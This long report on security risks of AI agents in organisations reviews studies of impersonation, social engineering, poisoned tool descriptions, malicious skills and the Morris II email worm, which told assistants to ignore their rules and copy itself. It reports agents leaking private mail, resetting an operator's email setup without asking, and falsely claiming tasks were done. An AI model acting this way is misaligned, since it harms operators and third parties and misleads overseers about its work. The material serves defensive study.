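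*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, using fake job interviews and one of its internal AI tools. In November, co-chief executive Yi He said the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted when Binance introduced internal AI tools, according to *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026). Binance plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require, according to *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026). InternetUA cautioned that the final technical cause was still unknown, so it is too early to blame the permissions.

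Even a correct permission can become outdated. Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts up and then reuse the result, which is called cached authorisation. If the pump firm starts its agent at nine and withdraws its access to contracts at noon, the agent may keep reading them all afternoon. The agencies describe a support agent with a compromised scheduling component. Because the agent relies on cached decisions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission on each request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work, including sub-agents that might otherwise continue after their supervisor stops.

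### Stolen credentials and impersonated agents

An attacker with a copy of an agent's credentials can impersonate the agent to other software without misleading the model, because agents often identify themselves with a secret key or token that works for whoever presents it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the theft and reuse of such tokens as a separate threat from the confused deputy. This attack also differs from impersonating the operator in a conversation with the agent.

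A thief who has the agent's key can bypass the model's training and any checks in the agent's own scaffolding, so only checks made by the service that receives the request limit what the thief can reach. If the pump firm's approval screen is part of the agent's software and the bank accepts any payment that carries the agent's key, the thief can make payments without the manager's approval. Requiring her approval in the payment system itself would prevent this.

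Static keys, which stay the same for months or years, give a thief more time to use them. Shared keys also make it hard to tell which agent took an action, and replacing one after a theft disrupts every agent that uses it. The agencies recommend a separate cryptographic identity for each agent and credentials that expire when the job is done.

The best measurements cover the servers that offer tools to agents, not the agents themselves. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools without identifying themselves, and another 29 per cent relied on static tokens or keys. Most of the open servers the team sampled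 were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Missing checks are therefore common, but the 40 per cent figure probably overstates how often they expose anything valuable. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) recorded authentication deficiencies in 380 of 414 audited servers, though a server with a deficiency may still have some authentication.

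Excessive permissions are also common in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. *SkillScope* (2026) confirmed excessive privileges in thousands of published skills, including 2,211 in the "tools" category. Published skills may not be in use, so this too is indirect evidence about what happens inside organisations.

### Unregistered agents

A firm can work out an agent's reach only if it knows the agent exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) attributes most unregistered agents to well-meaning employees who install them to get more done, often without knowing that their employer has a policy. Others come from developers and analysts who write their own. A home-made agent may be a short script that calls a rented model and runs commands, with no product name or installer for the security team to look for. At the pump firm, a buyer might use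 her own password to connect such a script to the purchasing mailbox. The firm would then have a second agent that suppliers could write to, and the logs would show its actions as hers.

Organizations lose track of other agents later. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) uses the term "orphaned" for AI identities that remain active after the project they served has ended. When an employee leaves a company, the personnel department normally has their account closed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), software accounts often fall outside that process, and nobody reviews their permissions.

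There seems to be no independent count of unregistered agents. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, in which 82 per cent of organisations had unknown agents. But Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, and the figure does not measure how many agents each organisation had missed or what those agents could do.

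The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents, comparing it regularly with those actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. This would stop a script that presents an unknown key, but not the buyer's script, which logs in to the mail system with her password and so looks like the buyer herself.

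## Agents dealing with people who are not their operators

The pump firm's mail system cannot distinguish a buyer from a script that uses her password, and agents have similar difficulty identifying people. Suppose the firm adds its procurement agent to a group chat with the buyers and some regular suppliers, and someone whose display name matches the purchasing manager's asks for last month's orders. The agent has to judge whether this is the manager, whether the person may see the orders, and whether to answer, ask a question, refuse or alert someone. A buyer could check by walking over to the manager's desk, but the agent has only its context and tools. If it sends the orders to a supplier's sales representative, the firm has a leak even though every program worked as designed.

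Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for getting people to act through impersonation, misplaced trust or pressure. It works on agents too.

### The *Agents of Chaos* study

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants, and talked to people on Discord, a group-chat service. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and memory files. It could run commands on the machine and rewrite its own standing instructions. Four agents, including Ash and Jarvis, used the model Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6. The paper presents eleven case studies and five further attempts that the agents resisted.

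The agents Doug and Mira did most of what a researcher with no authority over them asked, such as listing and transferring files, as long as the request did not look harmful. They did so even when the request did not serve their operator. Another researcher put more pressure on the agent Ash. The researcher rejected Ash's suggestions for solving a problem with his mail, accused it of breaching his privacy, said that time was running out, and then asked for a table of recent messages. Ash sent him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine that were unrelated to him.

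Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the social security number but disclosed everything when the researcher asked for the whole email. The refusal evidently depended on how the outsider worded the request, not on whether he had a right to the information.

In the impersonation test, a researcher took the display name of Ash's operator. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory and configuration files, change its own name and reassign administrative access.

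The disproportionate response began when a researcher who was not Ash's operator emailed it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked Ash to delete the message, but it had no tool for deleting mail. As she kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting its entire email setup, asked her to confirm, and did it. It did not check with its operator, who had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The reset did not delete the message, which was still in the mailbox on the mail provider's website. Shapira and colleagues later write that Ash deleted the operator's "entire mail server", but by their own account it wiped only the local setup.

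Ash also gave in to emotional pressure. It had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. He dismissed every remedy as inadequate. Ash offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and eventually agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its whole memory file. The dispute ended when the operator told Ash it could stay. Because the complaint was justified, an apology and a correction were reasonable, and it was hard to say when the demands became an attack.

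The other six case studies are more varied:

- *Endless work.* A researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, but Ash also started background programs with no stopping condition.
- *Full storage.* About ten emails with large attachments were enough to put a mail server out of action.
- *Interference by a supplier.* Replies about Hong Kong politics and AI censorship broke off with an "unknown error", which the paper attributes to the company that provides Kimi.
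- *An editable rulebook.* Ash saved a link to a "constitution" that an outsider could keep changing. It later followed new rules in the document and removed people from the Discord server.
- *Defamation.* A researcher posing as the operator got Ash to email its contacts a fabricated warning about a dangerous man. This test took place after the two weeks.
- *Cooperation.* Doug helped Mira learn to download research papers. This was mostly useful behaviour, so the eleven case studies are not eleven security breaches.

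### What the agents resisted

One researcher tried to get an agent to spread hostile instructions to other agents, first through encoded text and then through an image. The agent decoded the text, read the image and refused both times. The researcher also typed false system settings and administrator tags meant to show that the safety rules were off. The agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and held to this through more than 14 variations.

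In another test, an agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, although the researcher presented the task as a harmless technical challenge. Jarvis, which had already disclosed the bank account number, refused to change that number in the stored mail. It said it would use only the proper mail interface, even though it shared storage with the mail server.

The agents Doug and Mira rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their operator and said that a thief had taken over his accounts. The decision was correct, but the reasoning was weak. They sent a message to the operator's Discord account to confirm his identity, but a thief in control of that account would have confirmed it too. Each agent also took the other's agreement as reassurance, although both were relying on the same account. They rejected the other forms of proof that the researcher offered, so an operator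 who really had lost his accounts might have been unable to regain control.

In the fifth case, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later shared summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like social engineering, and Mira said it would stop complying. Agents can evidently pass on caution as well as unsafe practices.

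The eleven case studies and five resisted attempts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers, for example, had tried to impersonate the operator before one succeeded. The study aimed to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example of each. The setup also made damage easy. The agents had unrestricted access to the command line, sometimes with administrator rights, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Ash might not have reset its email if it had been given a way to delete messages.

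### How often social engineering works

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing rates, at least in simulation. Agents controlled a fictional user's payments, messages and other applications, while another model played a fraudster who could only send messages. The fraudster might pretend to be a relative, ask for $50 for parking and work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked credentials.

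On the 160 Chinese tasks, fraud success rates ranged from 16.9 per cent against GPT-6 to 84.3 per cent against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For the models used in *Agents of Chaos*, the rates were 35.0 per cent against Opus 4.6 and 36.2 per cent against Kimi. On the English tasks, which were not run on GPT-6, rates ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 per cent. The tasks were deliberately hard. In half of them the agent had no honest way to check the fraudster's story, and in a quarter accomplices were ready to confirm it. The rates therefore reflect the risk from a well-prepared fraudster better than the risk from an average scam email.

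Every model verified less than a third of the claims it could have checked, and GPT-6 verified only 13.8 per cent. Checking more often did not necessarily make a model safer. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest verification rate among the standard models, at 31.6 per cent, but lost to the fraudster in 75 per cent of tasks. A check helps only if the agent acts on the result and the person confirming the story is not an accomplice.

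### False reports of completion

Ash reported that the secret was gone when the email was still in the mailbox. In the dispute over names, it said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote. A false report can do more damage than an admitted failure because people rely on it. If the procurement agent tells the manager that it has warned the accounts staff about a suspicious invoice, she will probably not warn them herself.

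*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the actual state of the system. On AppWorld, a test of agents in simulated personal apps, false claims of success accounted for 75.8 per cent of failures among agents designed to signal when they had finished. Rates ranged from 13 to 89 per cent across models. AI judges were poor at detecting these false claims because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was complete.

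Many false reports seem to begin with a partial success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3 per cent of unfaithful claims in its sample as overstating what the agent had achieved. In one database task, the agent announced "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, but its code skipped a required step in some cases. Ash similarly reset something and wrongly concluded that the message was gone. An agent can produce such a report without intending to deceive.

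According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores false claims of task completion in its Claude 5 system cards, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours of GPT-5.6. Anthropic also acknowledged that Opus 5 can relay claims from sub-agents without verifying them, so an agent that did none of the work can pass a false report to the operator.

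Telling a model to be careful can make its reports less accurate. When He and colleagues added safety instructions to GLM-5, the fraudster's success rate fell from 61.8 to 36.9 per cent, but the number of actions the model falsely claimed to have taken rose from 187 to 221. Some models told the fraudster that they had called the police when they had not. A false claim like this may do little harm in a conversation with a criminal, but an operator needs to know whether anyone called. Checking the payment record or the outbox is safer than relying on the agent's summary.

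### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues divide the failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design. They call the agent's lack of a designated private workspace an engineering gap, for example. The fundamental problems they list include the model's inability to separate instructions from data and the agent's lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom it serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive. The agents also lost track of who could see what. Ash promised to reply only by email while it was posting about the secret in a public channel.

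The paper accepts that some problems belong to both categories, but it still seems to classify too many as fundamental. It cites the successful impersonation of Ash's operator as an example of a fundamental problem. Discord gives every account a permanent ID, though, and ordinary software could compare it with the operator's before passing on any privileged request. The model could still be fooled, but this impersonation would have failed. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent the ID, and reasonably object that not every platform has one that can be trusted.

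Later experiments also show that better information can prevent some failures of this kind. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), 13 customer-service agents each changed the wrong customer's account in 11 to 20 of 87 conversations without telling the user. When the lookup tool returned complete information, 11 of the 13 did so at most twice. Adding a sentence of policy was less useful. The two newest models stopped changing wrong accounts, but only because they stopped changing accounts at all.

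*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested what agents do when the person in charge changes partway through a task. The table shows in how many of 36 runs each agent completed an action that was no longer authorised.

| Model family | No warning | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The status tool helped only the GPT agent, which used it 34 times after the change. Gemma used it six times and Qwen never did. The same fix can work for one model and fail for another, so it is risky to call a failure contingent before testing the fix on the model in question.

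A harder problem remains when the right response depends on an agreement that no system has recorded. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical emails. In one, a business partner invites the assistant to confirm a meeting slot. The other adds a false claim that somebody has already authorised the assistant to act. The agent must know who gave permission to tell whether such a claim is true, because the wording doesn't show it. If the pump firm's manager approves a supplier's request by phone and nobody writes it down, even perfect software has no record to check the supplier's email against.

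Software outside the model can limit the harm from its mistakes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in a simulated world with traps, such as a private detail that could slip into a group email. Models with only basic instructions avoided violations in 59 to 75 per cent of trap runs, and OpenClaw did so in 74 per cent. Fo, an assistant with its own instructions and guardrails, avoided them in 94 per cent. With the guardrails on, Fo still drafted many of the same unwanted emails, but the software held them and asked the user. It also sometimes removed details that the user had wanted to share. The researchers work for Wajo, the company that makes Fo, so the size of Fo's lead needs independent confirmation.

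### Social pressure in trade

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tested an agent's judgement by having Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, refused to supply harmful items, but staff talked it into discounts and free products, including a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees and so qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

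Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, with newer models, better tools and an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Seymour used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more than adding a supervisor. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems, because it led them to behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

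Anthropic then let journalists try the shop. In The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), a reporter needed more than 140 messages to persuade the first version of Claudius to hold a giveaway. A colleague then cited a fake company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. The shop ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

The second version was stricter until the reporter produced forged board documents that suspended Seymour's authority. Claudius warned Seymour of an apparent fraud attempt, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the documents, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long conversation might have filled the model's context and made it lose track of its goals.

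A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, did better against a forgery. It rejected a fake letter on hotel stationery when about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One rejected letter is weak evidence of progress, since the *Journal*'s staff had three weeks to find an approach that worked. Vendo also lost track of several orders while handling a flood of requests, and recorded items as procured when they were not.

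An agent can cost its operator money even when nobody deceives it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees negotiated 186 sales of personal belongings in a market that was not designed to be hostile. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model earned sellers an average of $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. If the pump firm's agent kept losing to a supplier's better negotiator, the manager might not notice from individual orders.

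### Are agents like employees?

People can manipulate agents with familiar tricks, so research on human security behaviour might help to protect agents. Kürtz (2026), in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, combines psychological theories with the experience of security managers. In his model, behaviour depends partly on the individual's motivation, knowledge and skills, and partly on the organisation's culture, rules and roles, the usability of its systems and immediate pressures. He proposes counterparts to these factors for agents but does not test them.

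| Human factor | Proposed counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Standing instructions | Partly: colleagues recognise and uphold a person's role, but an outsider's text can override an agent's instructions |
| Organisational culture | The training that shapes a model's behaviour, or its work with other agents | Poorly for most operators: a firm can change its own culture, but the developer trains the model |
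| Avoiding inconvenient controls | Preferring sources that software can read easily | Plausible, but it needs a test |
| Guessing to be helpful | Inventing facts | Well as a description: Claudius made up a payment account |

The analogy between agents and people works best for the circumstances of an attack. Urgency, guilt and claims of authority influenced agents in these studies, and Vendo made mistakes when it had too much to do. Set procedures helped Claudius, as they often help people.

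It works less well for prompt injection, which Kürtz regards as essentially social engineering against agents. When He et al. added injected commands to the fraudster's messages, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1 to 68.8 per cent, while the rate against Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, adding the commands should not have had opposite effects on the two models. Perhaps the crude commands alerted Opus to the fraud.

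An employee who had caught an impostor in one room would also be unlikely to obey the same person next door, but Ash obeyed an impostor it had already caught when the conversation moved to a new channel. A second employee may have a different background and notice what the first one missed, whereas Seymour was largely a copy of Claudius. Theories of human compliance include fear of dismissal, which has no obvious counterpart in an agent.

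Some of the differences favour the defender. The pump firm could try the false manager's request on a copy of its agent hundreds of times, changing the name, the channel and the excuse, and correct the setup after each failure. A human buyer would recognise the trick by the second attempt, so the firm could not test one in the same way.

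## Tools, code and add-ons from outside suppliers

Tests on a copy of the agent cover only the components it has at the time. Suppose a buyer later gives the pump firm's agent an add-on that looks up metal prices. Someone outside the firm wrote both the add-on's code and the text that explains it to the model, and either could contain an attack.

### How agents acquire components

- *Tool servers.* Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server supplies each tool with a description in ordinary language, which the scaffolding puts in the model's context. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official public registry, where anyone can publish one.
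- *Skills.* A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, which run on the user's own machine. As Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé explain in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), the agent at first sees little more than a name and a short description. It loads the full instructions when it decides that the skill suits the task.
- *Software packages.* Coding agents install packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026).
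- *Other firms' agents.* A supplier might offer an agent that answers questions about delivery dates. The pump firm would see its replies but not its model, its instructions or its tools.

### One skill from publication to use

A skill called "Yahoo Finance" appeared in early 2026 on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant software. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes what it did. A buyer who wanted metal prices might well have installed it, and at each stage would have had to trust something they had not seen.

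Buyers of agent skills trust publishers they don't know. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, and did not verify the publisher's identity. Buyers also trust the marketplace's rankings when choosing a skill, and attackers on ClawHub inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills above legitimate ones.

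No antivirus engine flagged the file, because it contained almost no code, so scanning it would not have warned a cautious buyer. Its instructions included installing a "prerequisite" from another website, so users who followed them trusted a file the marketplace had never hosted. On a Mac, the prerequisite led through an obscured script to a version of Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

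Even if the setup is not malicious, the buyer still has to trust that the instructions, and any pages they link to, will not change after installation.

### Misleading descriptions and lookalike names

In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model, such as an order to read a password file first and not mention it. This is a prompt injection that arrives with the list of tools. The model reads the list before choosing a tool, so the hidden instructions can influence the model even if it never calls the poisoned tool.

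Agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. In a laboratory test, *MCPSecBench* (2025) offered applications a choice between a harmless tool and a malicious one whose description closely matched the user's request. All three applications chose the malicious tool every time.

In squatting, an attacker publishes a component under a name that users or agents will mistake for a legitimate one. When *MCPSecBench* gave a malicious tool almost the same name as a genuine one, none of the three applications could tell them apart, and the choice looked random. The agencies also apply the term to agents. For example, the pump firm's agent might send an enquiry to an impostor agent with a supplier's name.

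Estimates of how common poisoned descriptions are vary widely. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 open-source servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports suspicious descriptions in 18 of 67,057 servers from six registries. Kraishan found none in the 14,353 servers whose code he scanned.

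Kraishan's scanner looked for fixed patterns, so it would miss a well-disguised instruction. When he checked its warnings about command injection by hand, only 17 per cent were correct. He suspects that similar false alarms explain part of the disagreement between studies. Openly poisoned descriptions are probably rare in the official registry.

Carelessness is more common. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that 7.6 per cent of the scanned servers had a serious weakness, usually that strangers could reach them without logging in. Li and Gao identified 833 vulnerable servers. An attacker who takes over a vulnerable server can send text to every agent that uses it, even if the server's operator is not malicious.

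### Components that change after approval

In a "rug pull", a component works as expected until people trust it and then becomes malicious. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers and found that 40.6 per cent had changed silently at least once, for example with a new description but all the same identifiers. Servers can also disappear, and *Exposed by Design* found that 41.6 per cent of those it had confirmed were gone within three days.

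The most worrying change in Kraishan's data is that 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. He thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry and to the agents already using the server. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it cannot show when a tool starts doing something else.

In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, 2026). The skill sent agents to a link for further instructions, and AIR changed the content at that link after the reviews (Hoppe, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, 2026). AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, though this is its own count and it sells security products. The method would work at any scale because no scanner can check what a link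 will return in the future.

Criminals use delayed changes too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, but downloads are not a reliable measure of victims, especially on marketplaces where attackers can inflate the figures.

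### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that depends on a package that does not exist. An attacker can collect these invented names, register one and wait for a developer or a coding agent to install it. Security specialists call this slopsquatting.

In April 2026, Churilov gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each, and in November checked the package names they had produced against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. All five models produced 104 of the same nonexistent names. Outsiders cannot register all of these names, but an attacker who registered one could reach users of several AI companies.

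Attackers have been slow to exploit package names that models invent. Of 2,282 such names, somebody had registered 25 after about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, and attackers might try to reuse them.

These figures come from plain code generation with models that have since been replaced. An agent that searches the registry before installing a package might avoid many of the mistakes, but when an agent installs packages unsupervised, there is no developer who might notice an odd name.

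*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that coding models running on a user's own computer invented package names in up to 10 per cent of cases on routine tasks, and in 40 to 73 per cent on prompts designed to provoke it. Raj and Sahu built a tool that checks whether a package exists. This check rejects a name that nobody has registered, but accepts it as soon as an attacker registers it, so they added a classifier that judges the package's name and registry data.

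### How many skills are malicious

The best-documented incidents happened on ClawHub. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal reported that it had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and that hundreds had malicious characteristics. One user had published 314 of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that by 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which was responsible for 677.

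The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer. Bitdefender found that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Academic scans of larger collections found far lower shares of malicious skills.

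| Scan | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues, three marketplaces | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe their method in the most detail. They collected skills in January 2026 and searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates, and they ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake credentials to see what it did. Two researchers then manually reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. The team confirmed 157 skills as malicious, and the registries later removed all of them.

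The 0.16 per cent is a lower bound, and the true figure may be much higher. When the team re-examined a tenth of the rejected candidates, about 2 per cent were attacks that the tests had missed. Another 93 per cent contained triggers that had not activated within the 60-second test. Some of these candidates may be harmless, but nobody observed what they do once triggered.

Etteib and colleagues also give a minimum count of malicious skills. They scanned ClawHub after it had grown to 30,228 skills and confirmed 48 there as malicious. Of the 359 flagged skills they reviewed, 121 remained in dispute. They set their detector to flag only the clearest cases, so the count doesn't prove that the marketplace had become safer since February.

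A few prolific publishers can also change the percentages greatly. One actor produced 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A buyer's chance of installing a bad skill depends on what the buyer searches for and what the marketplace ranks first, so none of these percentages measures it.

### What is new about this supply chain

Much of the risk from outside suppliers is familiar, since attackers published lookalike packages and hijacked maintainers' accounts long before agents existed. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from real marketplaces used a fake prerequisite, and most of the malware was conventional. Popularity is still a poor guide to safety. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and its number of weaknesses.

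A more important difference is that skills include written instructions. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2 per cent of the flaws in malicious skills were in the main instruction file and only 8.5 per cent were in executable code. Not all of these flaws involve a new kind of attack, since an instruction file can contain an ordinary command to download malware. Attacks that work by instructing the agent, for instance to suppress a security warning, made up 33.1 per cent of the flaws.

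Attacks hidden in skills are hard to filter. Many defences against prompt injection try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, as Etteib and colleagues point out, but a skill consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. A hostile sentence sits among dozens of legitimate ones and looks much like them.

The agent also chooses some of its tools and skills itself. A programmer normally selects a library before the program runs, whereas an agent may pick a tool or load a skill in the middle of a job without the manager knowing. Malicious packages usually run when someone installs or imports them, but a malicious skill runs during a task. *MalSkillBench* notes that theft can therefore look like part of the work, as when reading credentials looks like setting up a login. In one case, a skill's script rewrote the agent's prompt so that spreading the skill became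 part of the agent's purpose.

### Controls and what they cost

The agencies recommend a trusted registry of outside components, a list of approved tools and versions, and a software bill of materials (an inventory of the parts inside a product). Pinning a component to one exact version prevents an update from replacing it unnoticed.

| Control | What it helps with | What it leaves open | Main cost |
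|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Lookalikes and the agent's own bad choices | An approved supplier that turns hostile | Staff must review each tool, and users wait |
| Pinned version | Silent changes to installed code | Text behind links and changes on a remote server | Security fixes wait for review too |
| Bill of materials | Finding affected agents after an alert | Prevents nothing by itself | Someone must keep it current |
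| Trusted registry with signatures | Impostors and altered files | Harmful code from a genuine publisher | Less choice, and keys to manage |

Pinning works only if the software checks that the code it receives matches the pinned version. According to Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026), AIR disclosed in September 2026 that four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. For remote servers, Kraishan suggests that agents remember the host and alert the user if it changes, and that registries record versions of tool definitions and require fresh consent when a server moves.

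Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that a tool registered under an unexpected name can evade rules that block tools by name. It recommends refusing anything the rules do not cover. Microsoft also acknowledges that a signed and approved tool may still behave unsafely within its permissions.

Scanning skills is cheap enough to be routine. Etteib and colleagues used a small model's attention to select the top five passages in each skill, and a larger model to judge them. They estimated that running the larger model for the whole scan cost $34. On a sample with 65 malicious skills, their method caught 62, while two existing scanners caught 13 and 10. The comparison favours their method because the sample came from skills that their own detectors had flagged, but the existing scanners still missed most of the malicious skills in it.

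The pump firm may not need a skill for metal prices. One of its programmers could write a small tool, and its description, to fetch the price from a fixed address and reject anything except a number, so the data supplier could not send the agent an instruction. The supplier could still send a false price, and the firm would have to maintain the tool.

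## How failures spread between agents and through shared infrastructure

A false metal price does limited harm while only one agent has it. But the pump firm's agent might quote the price to a supplier, whose own agent then adjusts its offers to other customers. Failures can spread in three ways. A hostile instruction can make each agent that reads it send it on. An error can pass from agent to agent until several repeat it and the agents seem to agree. Many organisations can also depend on the same model or service, so one fault affects all of them even if their agents never communicate.

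### An email that copied itself

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) that plain text could spread the same way among AI email assistants. They called their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

The email assistants kept incoming mail in a searchable database and added relevant old messages to the model's context whenever they drafted a new one. The attacker sent an email instructing the model to ignore its usual rules, copy the email's full text into its reply and add private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stored this email like any other. When the assistant later retrieved it to draft a message to someone else, the model copied the text into the draft, and the next person's assistant stored it too. About one in five emails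 that the model wrote compromised a new assistant.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a later version of the study that followed the text over 20 hops from one assistant to the next. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text kept copying itself and leaking data almost every time, while with Gemini 1.5 Pro the success rate fell to 64 per cent. The researchers ran all of these tests in a laboratory, using assistants they had written themselves, and in some setups a person still had to send the draft.

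Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, a firm handling 200 harmless emails a day would get about three false alarms daily. The detector might have more trouble spotting a worm that still works after being reworded.

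### When an outbreak grows

Whether a hostile message keeps spreading depends on R, the average number of further agents that each infected agent infects:

R = n × p × q

Here n is the number of agents an infected agent contacts before someone removes the infection, p is the chance that a contacted agent processes the message, and q is the chance that the agent then obeys the message and passes it on.

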